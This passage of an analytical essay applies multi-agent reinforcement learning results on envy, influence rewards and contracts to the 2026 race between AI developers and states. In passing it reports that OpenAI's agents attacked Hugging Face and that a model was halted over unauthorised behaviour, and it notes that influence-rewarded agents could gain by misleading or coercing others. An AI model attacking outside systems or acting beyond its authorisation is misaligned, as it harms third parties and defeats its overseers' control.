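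A newer pledge also grows with success, but in smaller steps. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that the company owns. The board can choose to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If those rises compound, a tenfold increase in value contains five of them and would let the board bring the fund to 15%. The initial 5% would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that analysts expected when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

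Whether such a pledge makes a race safer depends on who gets the money. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams and public capabilities, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3 if a rival's victory is worth nothing to the loser. If the winner must give 20% of the prize to charity, winning is worth 0.8 instead of 1, and losing is still worth 0. The gain from overtaking and the loss from a disaster both shrink by a fifth, so neither team has a reason to take more care. If the 20% goes to the losing team instead, losing is worth 0.2, a quarter as much as winning. Enmity then falls from 1 to 0.75, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4.

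Anthropic mentions donations to charities and payments to particular groups of people, but not payments to competitors. The fund might make rivals less anxious to win if they care what the winner does with its wealth. But it also gives Anthropic a reason to grow faster, since a more valuable company can give away a larger share. Guilt has the opposite effect in Cleanup, because an agent loses reward by pulling further ahead.

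### A promise to help a rival

Guilt restrains the player who is ahead, but OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise about what the company will do if it is behind. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another project that is careful about safety and has acceptable values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

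Keeping this promise would free the leader from a close rival, and the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model needs that to choose more safety. Not For Private Gain reports that the clause containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had made publication of the charter a condition of the 2025 restructuring.

OpenAI's intentions are less clear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the clause, though Altman expects periods when the company will have to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The new principles did not remove the charter, so Euronews (2026) overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, OpenAI has said little about how it would apply the clause.

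The company would also have to decide for itself that a rival was close to success, careful enough and well intentioned, while it might still hope to win. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If two companies each believe they are about to succeed, neither has a reason to think the clause applies.

### Sharing between states

States have shared the benefits of a dangerous technology before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament.

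No treaty obliges the United States or China to share the gains from a decisive lead in AI. The United Nations General Assembly passed resolutions in 2024 that encourage countries to help poorer ones develop and use AI, but these aren't binding. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the American government a 5% stake. This could spread the gains among Americans, but it wouldn't leave China any better off if it lost the race. It would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates.

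States may reject even a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more. In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco represented this concern with a formula much like the envy term above. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the deal is worth

U = V − k(W − V)

to the state, where k measures how much it cares about the gap. A deal that gives one state 4 and the other 10 is worth 4 − 6k to the first, which refuses if k is above 2/3. Taken literally, the formula also rewards a state for being ahead, though Grieco thought states mainly feared falling behind.

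Robert Powell argued in 1991 that this concern comes from a state's circumstances, not its preferences. The states in his model care only about their own welfare. But if the losses from war are small enough to make it worth fighting, a partner that gains more from a deal can later use its advantage to attack. If the losses are too great, the unequal gains don't matter and both states can accept the deal.

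Duncan Snidal, also in 1991, showed that concern about relative gains quickly becomes less of an obstacle as the number of states grows. Suppose the two states in the example belong to a group of five, and the other three gain nothing. If the first state compares its gain of 4 with the other four states' average of 2.5, it comes out ahead and accepts the deal whatever its value of k. If it refused, it would fall behind any two states that made a deal without it.

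Both arguments suggest that relative gains will matter a great deal between the United States and China. They are the two leading powers in AI, and each may fear that the other will use a lead for military purposes. Nuclear weapons would make war between them extremely destructive, which should reduce the concern, unless one side expects AI to let it disarm the other.

Companies can't invade each other, but they may have similar fears if the winner takes the whole market. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a market where many companies can succeed as better than a race with one winner. In such a market, a company could more easily tolerate a rival's larger gains.

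### Does a laggard police the leader or speed up?

In Harvest, an envious agent can close the gap by fining the leader with the beam or by picking more apples itself. In the example with five agents, firing the beam improves a laggard's position by 2.75. Eating one extra apple improves it by 2.25, because the apple brings 1 point and reduces the laggard's envy by 1.25. Without the beam, eating faster is the obvious way to catch up, and envy more than doubles the value of each apple.

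The formula suggests that a developer that resents being behind and has no easy way to penalise the leader will speed up. The experiments did not test this, because every agent in Hughes and colleagues' versions of Harvest and Cleanup had a beam it could use to penalise others.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that envy makes a competitor who is behind move faster. After the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union hurried its own programme and tested a bomb four years later. OpenAI also responded to a rival's lead by improving its products. At the start of 2026, Anthropic received three quarters of the spending by some 120,000 companies that use its tools or OpenAI's, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. By September, after OpenAI had released a new model and new coding tools, the two companies' shares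 were roughly equal. However, self-interest would also lead a company to try to win back customers, so this case can't show that envy made OpenAI move faster.

However, most countries without nuclear weapons never tried to build them and accepted inspections instead. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. These four states faced serious threats, as one would expect from Powell's argument.

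AI developers also try to police each other, but their methods are slow and expensive. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The suit produced some useful information when Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified at the 2026 trial that the committee had formally requested delays to two models. Musk had helped found OpenAI and had personal reasons to sue, so his case is weak evidence of what other competitors would do.

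A company can also ask for rules that bind everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". It has since called for shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind, and has published a measure of its models' progress over time, although competitors could use the information. In Hughes and colleagues' games, every agent could see the others' running totals, and shared measures like this one would give developers a rough equivalent. But if the measures showed one company pulling far ahead, its rivals might use them to decide how fast they needed to go.

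### Can a company hold such a motive?

Guilt helped in Cleanup because the researchers built it into each agent's reward and kept it there throughout training, but companies can revise their stated aims. OpenAI has changed its mission statement six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), and it dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. In his principles, Altman promises to explain such changes but doesn't rule them out.

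A legal duty is harder to change. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must consider the public good as well as their investors' money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter to explain why this could matter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had distrusted him. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors from being forced to accept such an offer.

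Such a duty gives directors a good deal of freedom. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance the interests of stockholders, the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. It doesn't assign these interests weights like α and β in the formula, so directors could slow down or speed up and defend either choice as a reasonable balance. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty to consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The two delays show that its safety committee can impose a cost on the company. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and the committee has no publicly known staff of its own.

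Ordinary investors will have little formal power to make Anthropic race. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will elect most of the board, and the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (L.A. Times, 2026) criticises this arrangement because public shareholders get no say in how the company is run, but the arrangement also protects a company that wants to give up profit for safety.

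Anthropic still needs money and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that it has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic therefore has good reason to fear being the only guilty agent in a selfish group.

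Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different legal structures, all three put money before mission when the two conflict. OpenAI's pause in September is evidence against such a general claim. But the company paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face and under heavy public pressure, so the pause doesn't show that it would give up an advantage in ordinary circumstances.

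Leaders also leave, and their successors may care about different things. Anthropic has planned for this by arranging that, once most of the founders have gone, their special voting share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The staggered terms make a sudden takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but he thinks it is better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Until then, he notes, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety depends largely on seven people.

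## Rewards for influencing others

A careful company in a careless industry could make a difference if its example changed how the others behave. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave simulated agents an intrinsic reward for changing what other agents did, whether or not the change helped anyone.

### How to measure influence

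The reward depends on how a neighbour would have behaved if the agent had acted differently. For an agent k and a neighbour j, the program works this out as follows:

1. It finds how likely j is to take each possible action, given what k actually did.
2. It replaces k's action with others that k could have taken, keeps everything else the same, and finds j's probabilities in each case.
3. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the actions k was more likely to choose. The average describes how j would behave if it took no notice of k.
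4. It measures how far j's actual probabilities are from the average, and adds up the results for all of k's neighbours.

In symbols, with a for an action and sⱼ for what j can see,

influence of k = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the sum, over all actions, of the actual probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the actual probability to the average one. It is zero if k's action makes no difference to j. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

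Suppose k walks to the orchard half the time and stands still the other half. If k walks, j goes to the orchard with probability 0.9, and if k stands still, with probability 0.1. On average, j goes half the time. By walking, k therefore shifts j from 50/50 to 90/10, which earns it

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

Standing still earns k the same reward, because it shifts j equally far in the other direction. But if k walked 90% of the time, j's average would rise to 0.82, and k's influence would fall to about 0.15 nats per step. An agent that always does the same thing has no influence under this definition, however closely others follow it.

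The agent's full reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game, c is its influence, and α and β are weights the researchers choose.

### Three ways to have influence

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest, with five agents in each game. They compared each version with ordinary self-interested learners and with agents that had the same extra abilities but no reward for influence.

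In the first version, some agents were influencers, which acted first at each step. The other agents could see what the influencers had done, even when the influencers were out of view. One influencer worked best in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best setting also rewarded the agents being influenced, which gave them a direct reason to follow.

In the second version, agents also sent messages. At each step, every agent sent one symbol from a small set, and the others received it at the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning. One part of each agent's network chose its actions and learned only from the game's rewards. Another part chose the symbols and was also rewarded for influencing other agents. In Cleanup, this second part did best when it got no reward for apples.

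The program had to read the other agents' networks to calculate influence in these two versions. In the third version, each agent instead trained a second network to predict the other agents' next actions by watching them, then used this network to estimate what they would have done if the agent had acted differently. Each agent earned the influence reward only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions about the rest were less reliable.

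The final collective returns were as follows, with the scores for inequity aversion taken from Hughes and colleagues:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learners** | 89 | 485 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 275 | 750 |
| **Influence through actions** | 190 | 1,073 |
| **Influence through messages** | 166 | 951 |
| **Influence with a learned model of others** | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the ordinary learners in both games. Agents with the extra abilities but no influence reward also did worse, so the reward itself made a difference. But no version beat inequity aversion in both games. The learned model did best in Cleanup but fell well short of inequity aversion in Harvest, while the other two versions beat inequity aversion in Harvest but fell short of it in Cleanup.

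Each score comes from five runs with the best settings the researchers found. They discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because a group with only four pickers gets a high score without restraint. The influence agents still outscored the ordinary learners when the researchers multiplied the collective return by the measure of equality.

### The agent that pointed to apples

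In one Cleanup game, the researchers gave a single agent the influence reward. The other agents wandered about while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple.

This made its movements informative. When it set off towards an apple that a neighbour couldn't see, the neighbour became more likely to go that way too. When it stayed put, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. If the influencer had wandered around like the others, its neighbours would have learned nothing about the apples from its movements and had no reason to respond.

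Similarly, listeners sought only the game's rewards, so they learned to respond to a symbol in a message only if doing so helped them. Most of the time they paid little attention, and a sender's influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 training set-ups, the agents that were influenced most also tended to earn most, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

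Influence led to cooperation here because the agents could gain it by being useful, but the formula doesn't require this. An agent earns 0.37 nats for raising a neighbour's chance of cleaning from 50% to 90%, and the same amount for lowering it from 50% to 10%. An agent could also have gained influence by driving its neighbours away from the river with the fining beam. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may be uncooperative, and that the outcome may depend on the game and on the balance between the two rewards.

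A simpler experiment shows how much the results depend on the game. One agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either let it out or keep eating apples that never ran out. After training, ordinary learners never opened the box, whereas agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. Opening the box was both the kind thing to do and the easiest way to affect the other agent. The experiment can't show which of these led agents to open it, but the influence formula rewards only the effect.

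Messages are safer because a listener can ignore them, but this protection only works when agents interact repeatedly. An agent that sends misleading symbols loses its influence as the others learn to disregard it. Jaques and colleagues note that honesty may not benefit an agent in a single encounter. A developer that slowed down because of a rival's false promise to do the same might not get a chance to apply what it learned.

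### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practice, which they call a "race to the top". According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes other companies to adopt it.

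Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of Anthropic's hires say they joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This resembles the experiment with messages, because the rivals respond to information that helps them get something they want. It also suggests that a company that hears it is losing researchers over a safety practice will copy the practice only if the researchers are worth more than it costs. Publishing a policy is cheap, but delaying a release can be expensive. In the earlier example of a company with $50 billion in annual sales, releasing a model three months early brought in $1.25 billion, so the recruits would have to be worth more than that to make the company wait. Recruitment should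 therefore spread cheap practices much more easily than delays.

The evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's own account, which doesn't identify the practices or the companies. In his reply to the essay, Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite values they think it shares. Other companies may then overestimate how much researchers care about a practice. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

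### Which practices have spread?

The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which promised stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. Other leading companies followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In June 2025, Amodei said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted disclosure policies like Anthropic's. But CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he also warned that companies might lose their incentive to disclose as their models became more powerful, and that laws might be needed to provide one.

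A leader can also weaken a practice after others have copied it, and if influence works by example, rivals can copy the weakening too. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would call for it, before training a model that needed the third. When Anthropic released a model under the third level in May 2025, Obsolete found that the company's policy no longer fully met that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version of the policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

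Embedded evaluators spread faster, and the White House accord of September 2026 called for similar steps across the industry. But OpenAI copied the practice on narrower terms, which weakened it somewhat.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that proposed these evaluators, had less effect on the pace of development. Its second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree to limit that pace. Altman agreed that the pace should be controlled and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Amodei didn't expect example to be enough for this step. He wrote that Anthropic could adopt evaluators alone, but that limiting the pace required coordination.

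### Does leading speed everyone up?

The race to the top works best for the leading company, because customers and researchers follow it most closely. Amodei admits that this is a problem, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on balance, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that this does more harm than good if even the best practices are inadequate. He also argues that a company has less need to be first if it can exert this influence from second place, as Amodei concedes it can to some extent.

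Whether the bargain is good depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose that competition with a safety-minded leader shortens the time before dangerous AI arrives from 24 months to 18. The practices that rivals copy would then have to make each month of safety work a third more productive to break even. Nobody has measured either effect. OpenAI's effort to catch up with Anthropic in coding during 2026 suggests that a lead provokes rivals, but rivals would probably also have chased a leader that didn't care about safety. Anthropic's lead therefore does harm only to the extent that it speeds up the race more than another company's lead would have.

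### The pauses of 2026

If one developer's example can lead others to slow down, the effect should be easiest to see when a leading developer slows down alone. Two leading developers did so in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. On 28 September, it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The company was responding to problems with its own systems, so a rival that believed its models were under better control could easily conclude that the pause didn't concern it.

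Anthropic's delay was meant to set an example. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next frontier model, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if safety work hadn't progressed enough by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft.

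Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so Anthropic should lose less than that.

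The delay also looks small compared with the company's overall speed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough to resume. The post accepts that the schedule did change, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. A rival deciding whether to match the delay would have seen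 those releases and had only Anthropic's word that the next model was delayed.

Anthropic made a longer sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said the company had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. Tech Trenches notes that he explained this publicly only in October. A company that wants others to copy its restraint has to tell them about it at the time.

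### Did any rival slow down?

By early December 2026, no rival appeared to have announced a delay to match Anthropic's. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement calling for limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities, but it gave no threshold or date. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted commentary. These releases are weak evidence about Anthropic's influence, because Google must have trained the models before it could have reacted to the essay, and a slowdown in training would take months to show up in products.

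| One company's action | What rivals did | Effect on rivals' speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic publishes a scaling policy (2023)** | Wrote their own versions | None, unless a company holds back a model because of its policy |
| **Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators (September 2026)** | OpenAI admitted evaluators on narrower terms | Little |
| **OpenAI pauses training (September 2026)** | Anthropic later delayed a training run, for reasons of its own | Unclear |
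| **Anthropic delays pre-training (November 2026)** | Announced no matching delay by early December | None visible |

Anthropic's delay followed OpenAI's pause by a month or two, so it could be an example of influence in the other direction. But both companies had seen the attack on Hugging Face, and both had employees who were worried about the pace of development, which could also explain the delay. Jaques and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the neighbour's view and memory fixed while they varied the influencer's action, so an event both agents had seen couldn't be mistaken for influence. The same test isn't possible here, because we can't observe what Anthropic would have done in the autumn of 2026 if OpenAI hadn't paused.

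The 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies who signed an open letter in July 2026 doubted that setting an example would be enough. They described each company as under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to help develop ways of pacing the whole industry. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

A pause may even lead rivals to speed up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. The laggard stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, which suggests that a leader should publish its evidence of danger along with its decision to wait. In Gan's model, by contrast, rivals partly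 match one lab's slowdown. An agent would earn the influence reward for either reaction, since the reward depends only on how much the rival's behaviour changes.

Governments were less receptive than companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. If every American developer had matched Anthropic's six weeks, Chinese developers working at full speed could have closed between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size.

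## Contracts that transfer reward

When Anthropic delayed its training run in November 2026, it bore the cost whether or not any rival followed. An earlier agreement could have changed that, for example by making companies that kept going compensate those that waited. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, gave simulated agents a way to make such agreements. Their formal contracts work like this:

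1. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between agents according to what they do.
2. The other agents accept or refuse. The contract takes effect only if all of them accept.
3. The agents play the game and can still take any action they like.
4. The program moves reward between them as the contract requires. Whatever one agent pays, others receive, so the total stays the same.

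### Two worked examples

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players have accepted a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 1.5. The lone defector's payoff falls from 0 to −1.5, and the lone cooperator's rises from −3 to −1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

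Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, and any transfer above 1 would also make it better in both cases. Such a transfer removes greed, because a player who exploits a cooperator gains 1 but gives up more than that. It also removes fear, because a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 but receives more than that.

A public-goods game works similarly. Four players have one unit each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.2 and divides it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.3 to every player. The group gains 0.2 per unit, but the contributor loses 0.7. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up 0.2 ahead, but a player who keeps its unit while the others contribute theirs ends up 0.9 ahead.

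Suppose a contract charges each player a fixed amount per unit withheld and divides the money among the other three. Withholding a unit still saves a player 0.7, so contributing everything is the best choice if the charge is above 0.7. With a charge of 0.8, a player who keeps its unit ends up with 0.1 instead of 0.9, which is less than the 0.2 it would get by contributing. The charge has to be higher in larger groups because each player gets back less of what it contributes. The threshold for n players is 1 − 1.2/n, which is 0.4 for two players and 0.85 for eight.

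Contracts avoid two of the problems with the fining beam. They transfer points instead of destroying them, and they prevent second-order free-riding because the program collects the penalty.

### Why every equilibrium is optimal

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with contracts is socially optimal, meaning it maximizes the players' total reward.

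An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It is *subgame-perfect* if this also holds from every point the game could reach, including points those strategies never lead to. This rules out empty threats. For example, a player might threaten to refuse any contract that gives it less than half the gain. But if another player then offers it a third, it does better to accept, so the threat isn't part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

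The proof compares what the proposer could get from an optimal contract with what it gets from any other outcome:

1. Take a plan of play that gives the highest possible total, W. The proposer can write a contract that makes anyone who departs from the plan pay more than they gain by doing so.
2. Each of the other players would get some amount v by refusing. It accepts any contract that gives it more than v.
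3. The proposer can therefore offer each of them slightly more than v and keep nearly all of the rest, which is W minus the sum of the v's.
4. If the total were lower than W, the others would still get at least v each, so the proposer would be left with less. It would then do better to propose the optimal contract, so an outcome with a lower total can't be an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W is −2, and a player who refuses the contract gets −2 because both then defect. The proposer can therefore get 0. Under one contract that achieves this, the other player pays the proposer 1 if both cooperate, and if only one cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator 2.5. Both players then do best to cooperate. The proposer ends up with 0 and the other player with −2, so the proposer takes the whole gain of 2 that the contract creates.

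The theorem therefore concerns the total reward, not how fairly it is divided. It also assumes that players care only about their own reward. A player with even a little of the envy described earlier would refuse this contract, because it gets −2 either way and refusing leaves no gap between the players. The proposer would have to offer such a player a larger share. Between rival states that fear relative losses, bargaining over the gain could be as difficult as the original dilemma.

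### What the theorem assumes

*One proposer.* Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample with several proposers, and a simple bargaining game shows how proposers can fail to agree. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma states how much of the gain of 2 they want, and the contract takes effect only if their demands total no more than 2. If each demands all of it, there is no contract, and neither can do better by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing. The players can therefore get stuck at mutual defection even though both would benefit from an agreement.

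With three or more players, refusal can cause a similar problem even with only one proposer. If a player expects someone else to refuse, its own answer makes no difference, so it may as well refuse too. To rule this out, each player has to accept any contract it would prefer, even if it expects another player to block the contract.

Conduct must be observable, because a contract can't penalize a departure from the plan that nobody can detect. Either the players see the whole state of the game or there is some other way to detect departures.

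*Automatic enforcement.* The program collects every payment. No agent can refuse to pay, hide its reward or leave the game.

The set of allowed contracts must be rich enough to make cooperation worthwhile. In the four-player public-goods game, for example, no contract could make contributing worthwhile if the largest charge allowed were 0.5. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to cases where players see only part of the state, and found that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward there too. But agents with more contracts to explore take longer to learn which ones are good.

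### What the agents learned

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games, including public goods, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game, with groups of two, four and eight agents. The researchers fixed the form of the contract for each game, and the agents settled only the size of the payment.

In Harvest, the contract penalises defectors by making an agent transfer reward to the others when it picks an apple in a sparse part of the orchard. The penalty applies at the moment of overpicking, and there is no penalty for picking in dense patches. In Cleanup, the game itself doesn't reward agents for removing waste from the river, so the contract gives them a reward for doing so, which the other agents fund from their own rewards. If the transfer is 0.2 and there are five agents, each of the other four gives up 0.05.

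Agents found it hard to learn to use contracts and to play the game at the same time. Early in training they play badly under any contract, so even a good one looks worthless and they refuse it. They then get no practice under that contract and never find out that it is good. The researchers therefore split the training into two stages:

1. The program picks contracts at random and puts them into force. Each agent learns to play under all of them, with the terms of the current contract as part of its input.
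2. The agents stop changing how they play and learn which contracts to propose and accept. They can now judge a contract by the rewards it brings to agents that know how to respond to it.

In most settings, agents with contracts earned more in total than agents trained without them. The exceptions were Harvest with two agents and the public-goods game with larger groups. In Harvest, there may have been little to gain because two agents put less strain on the orchard than eight. In the public-goods game, the charge must rise with group size, so fewer of the randomly chosen contracts let agents experience full contribution.

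The experiments don't test the theorem directly, because a contract with one adjustable payment is much simpler than the contracts the proof relies on. The results are more encouraging in one respect, since simple contracts were often enough. But the hard part was deciding what counts as overpicking or a contribution, and the researchers had already done that. If the Cleanup contract had paid agents for standing near the river, they would have learned to stand there. AI developers would first have to agree on which safety work earns a payment.

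### Gifts without a contract

Agents can also give each other reward without any agreement. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) lets each agent attach a gift to its action. An agent that gives g loses g, and the other agents split that amount equally.

In a game played once, a gift can't change what the recipient does, because everyone acts at the same time, so the giver always does better by keeping the reward. Wang and colleagues prove that allowing gifts therefore doesn't change the equilibria in which nobody chooses at random, and that nobody gives a gift in any of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect. A contract payment can change what players do because it depends on their actions, and they know this before they act.

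Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach if there is more than one. In the researchers' Stag Hunt, two agents get 2 each for hunting together, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone gets −6 in the medium-risk version. Hunting is worth the risk only if the other agent hunts with probability q such that

2q − 6(1 − q) > 1, so q > 7/8.

Agents that are still learning are rarely that reliable, so they tend to settle for foraging. When the agents could give gifts during training, they learned to hunt together more often. Wang and colleagues argue that early gifts reduce the loss from hunting alone. Once the agents had learned to hunt, they no longer needed the gifts.

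Small favours between AI developers, such as sharing security research, could therefore help if their race is a Stag Hunt, but not if it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the proof covers only games played once. In a repeated game, an agent can cooperate only if it receives a gift, which creates equilibria that the original game doesn't have.

### Agents that learn to pay others

A more deliberate kind of gift pays another agent for doing something useful. An ordinary learner has trouble discovering this, because the payment costs it reward now and the recipient changes its behaviour only after many more episodes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built an agent that takes the other agents' learning into account:

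1. The agents play an episode. Each has a second neural network that looks at what the others did and decides how much to pay them.
2. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward from the game plus the payments it receives.
3. The agents play again with their new behaviour.
4. Each payer calculates how its payments changed the others' behaviour and how that affected its own reward from the game. It then adjusts the payments to increase this reward, minus a cost for paying.

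The researchers tried this in a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent can get a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1. Ordinary learners never earned a positive total. Agents that could transfer reward came close to the maximum total of 9, because the agent that left through the door learned to reward the other for pulling the lever.

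In Cleanup with two agents, one specialised in cleaning the river while the other ate almost all the apples and transferred reward to the cleaner. Together they earned much more than agents with inequity aversion and nearly as much as agents trained on a shared reward. At one stage, the agent giving the reward could distinguish an agent that removed waste from one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because its partner had stopped missing and it no longer had practice in telling the two apart.

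In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that could transfer reward learned to cooperate with each other. When one of them faced an ordinary learner, it gave the learner reward for cooperating but defected itself, so their combined reward was about −3 instead of the −2 from mutual cooperation. A transfer slightly above 1 is enough to make the ordinary learner cooperate. The giver then ends up with about −1 and the learner with about −2, so the giver does as well as it would under mutual cooperation and has no reason to stop defecting.

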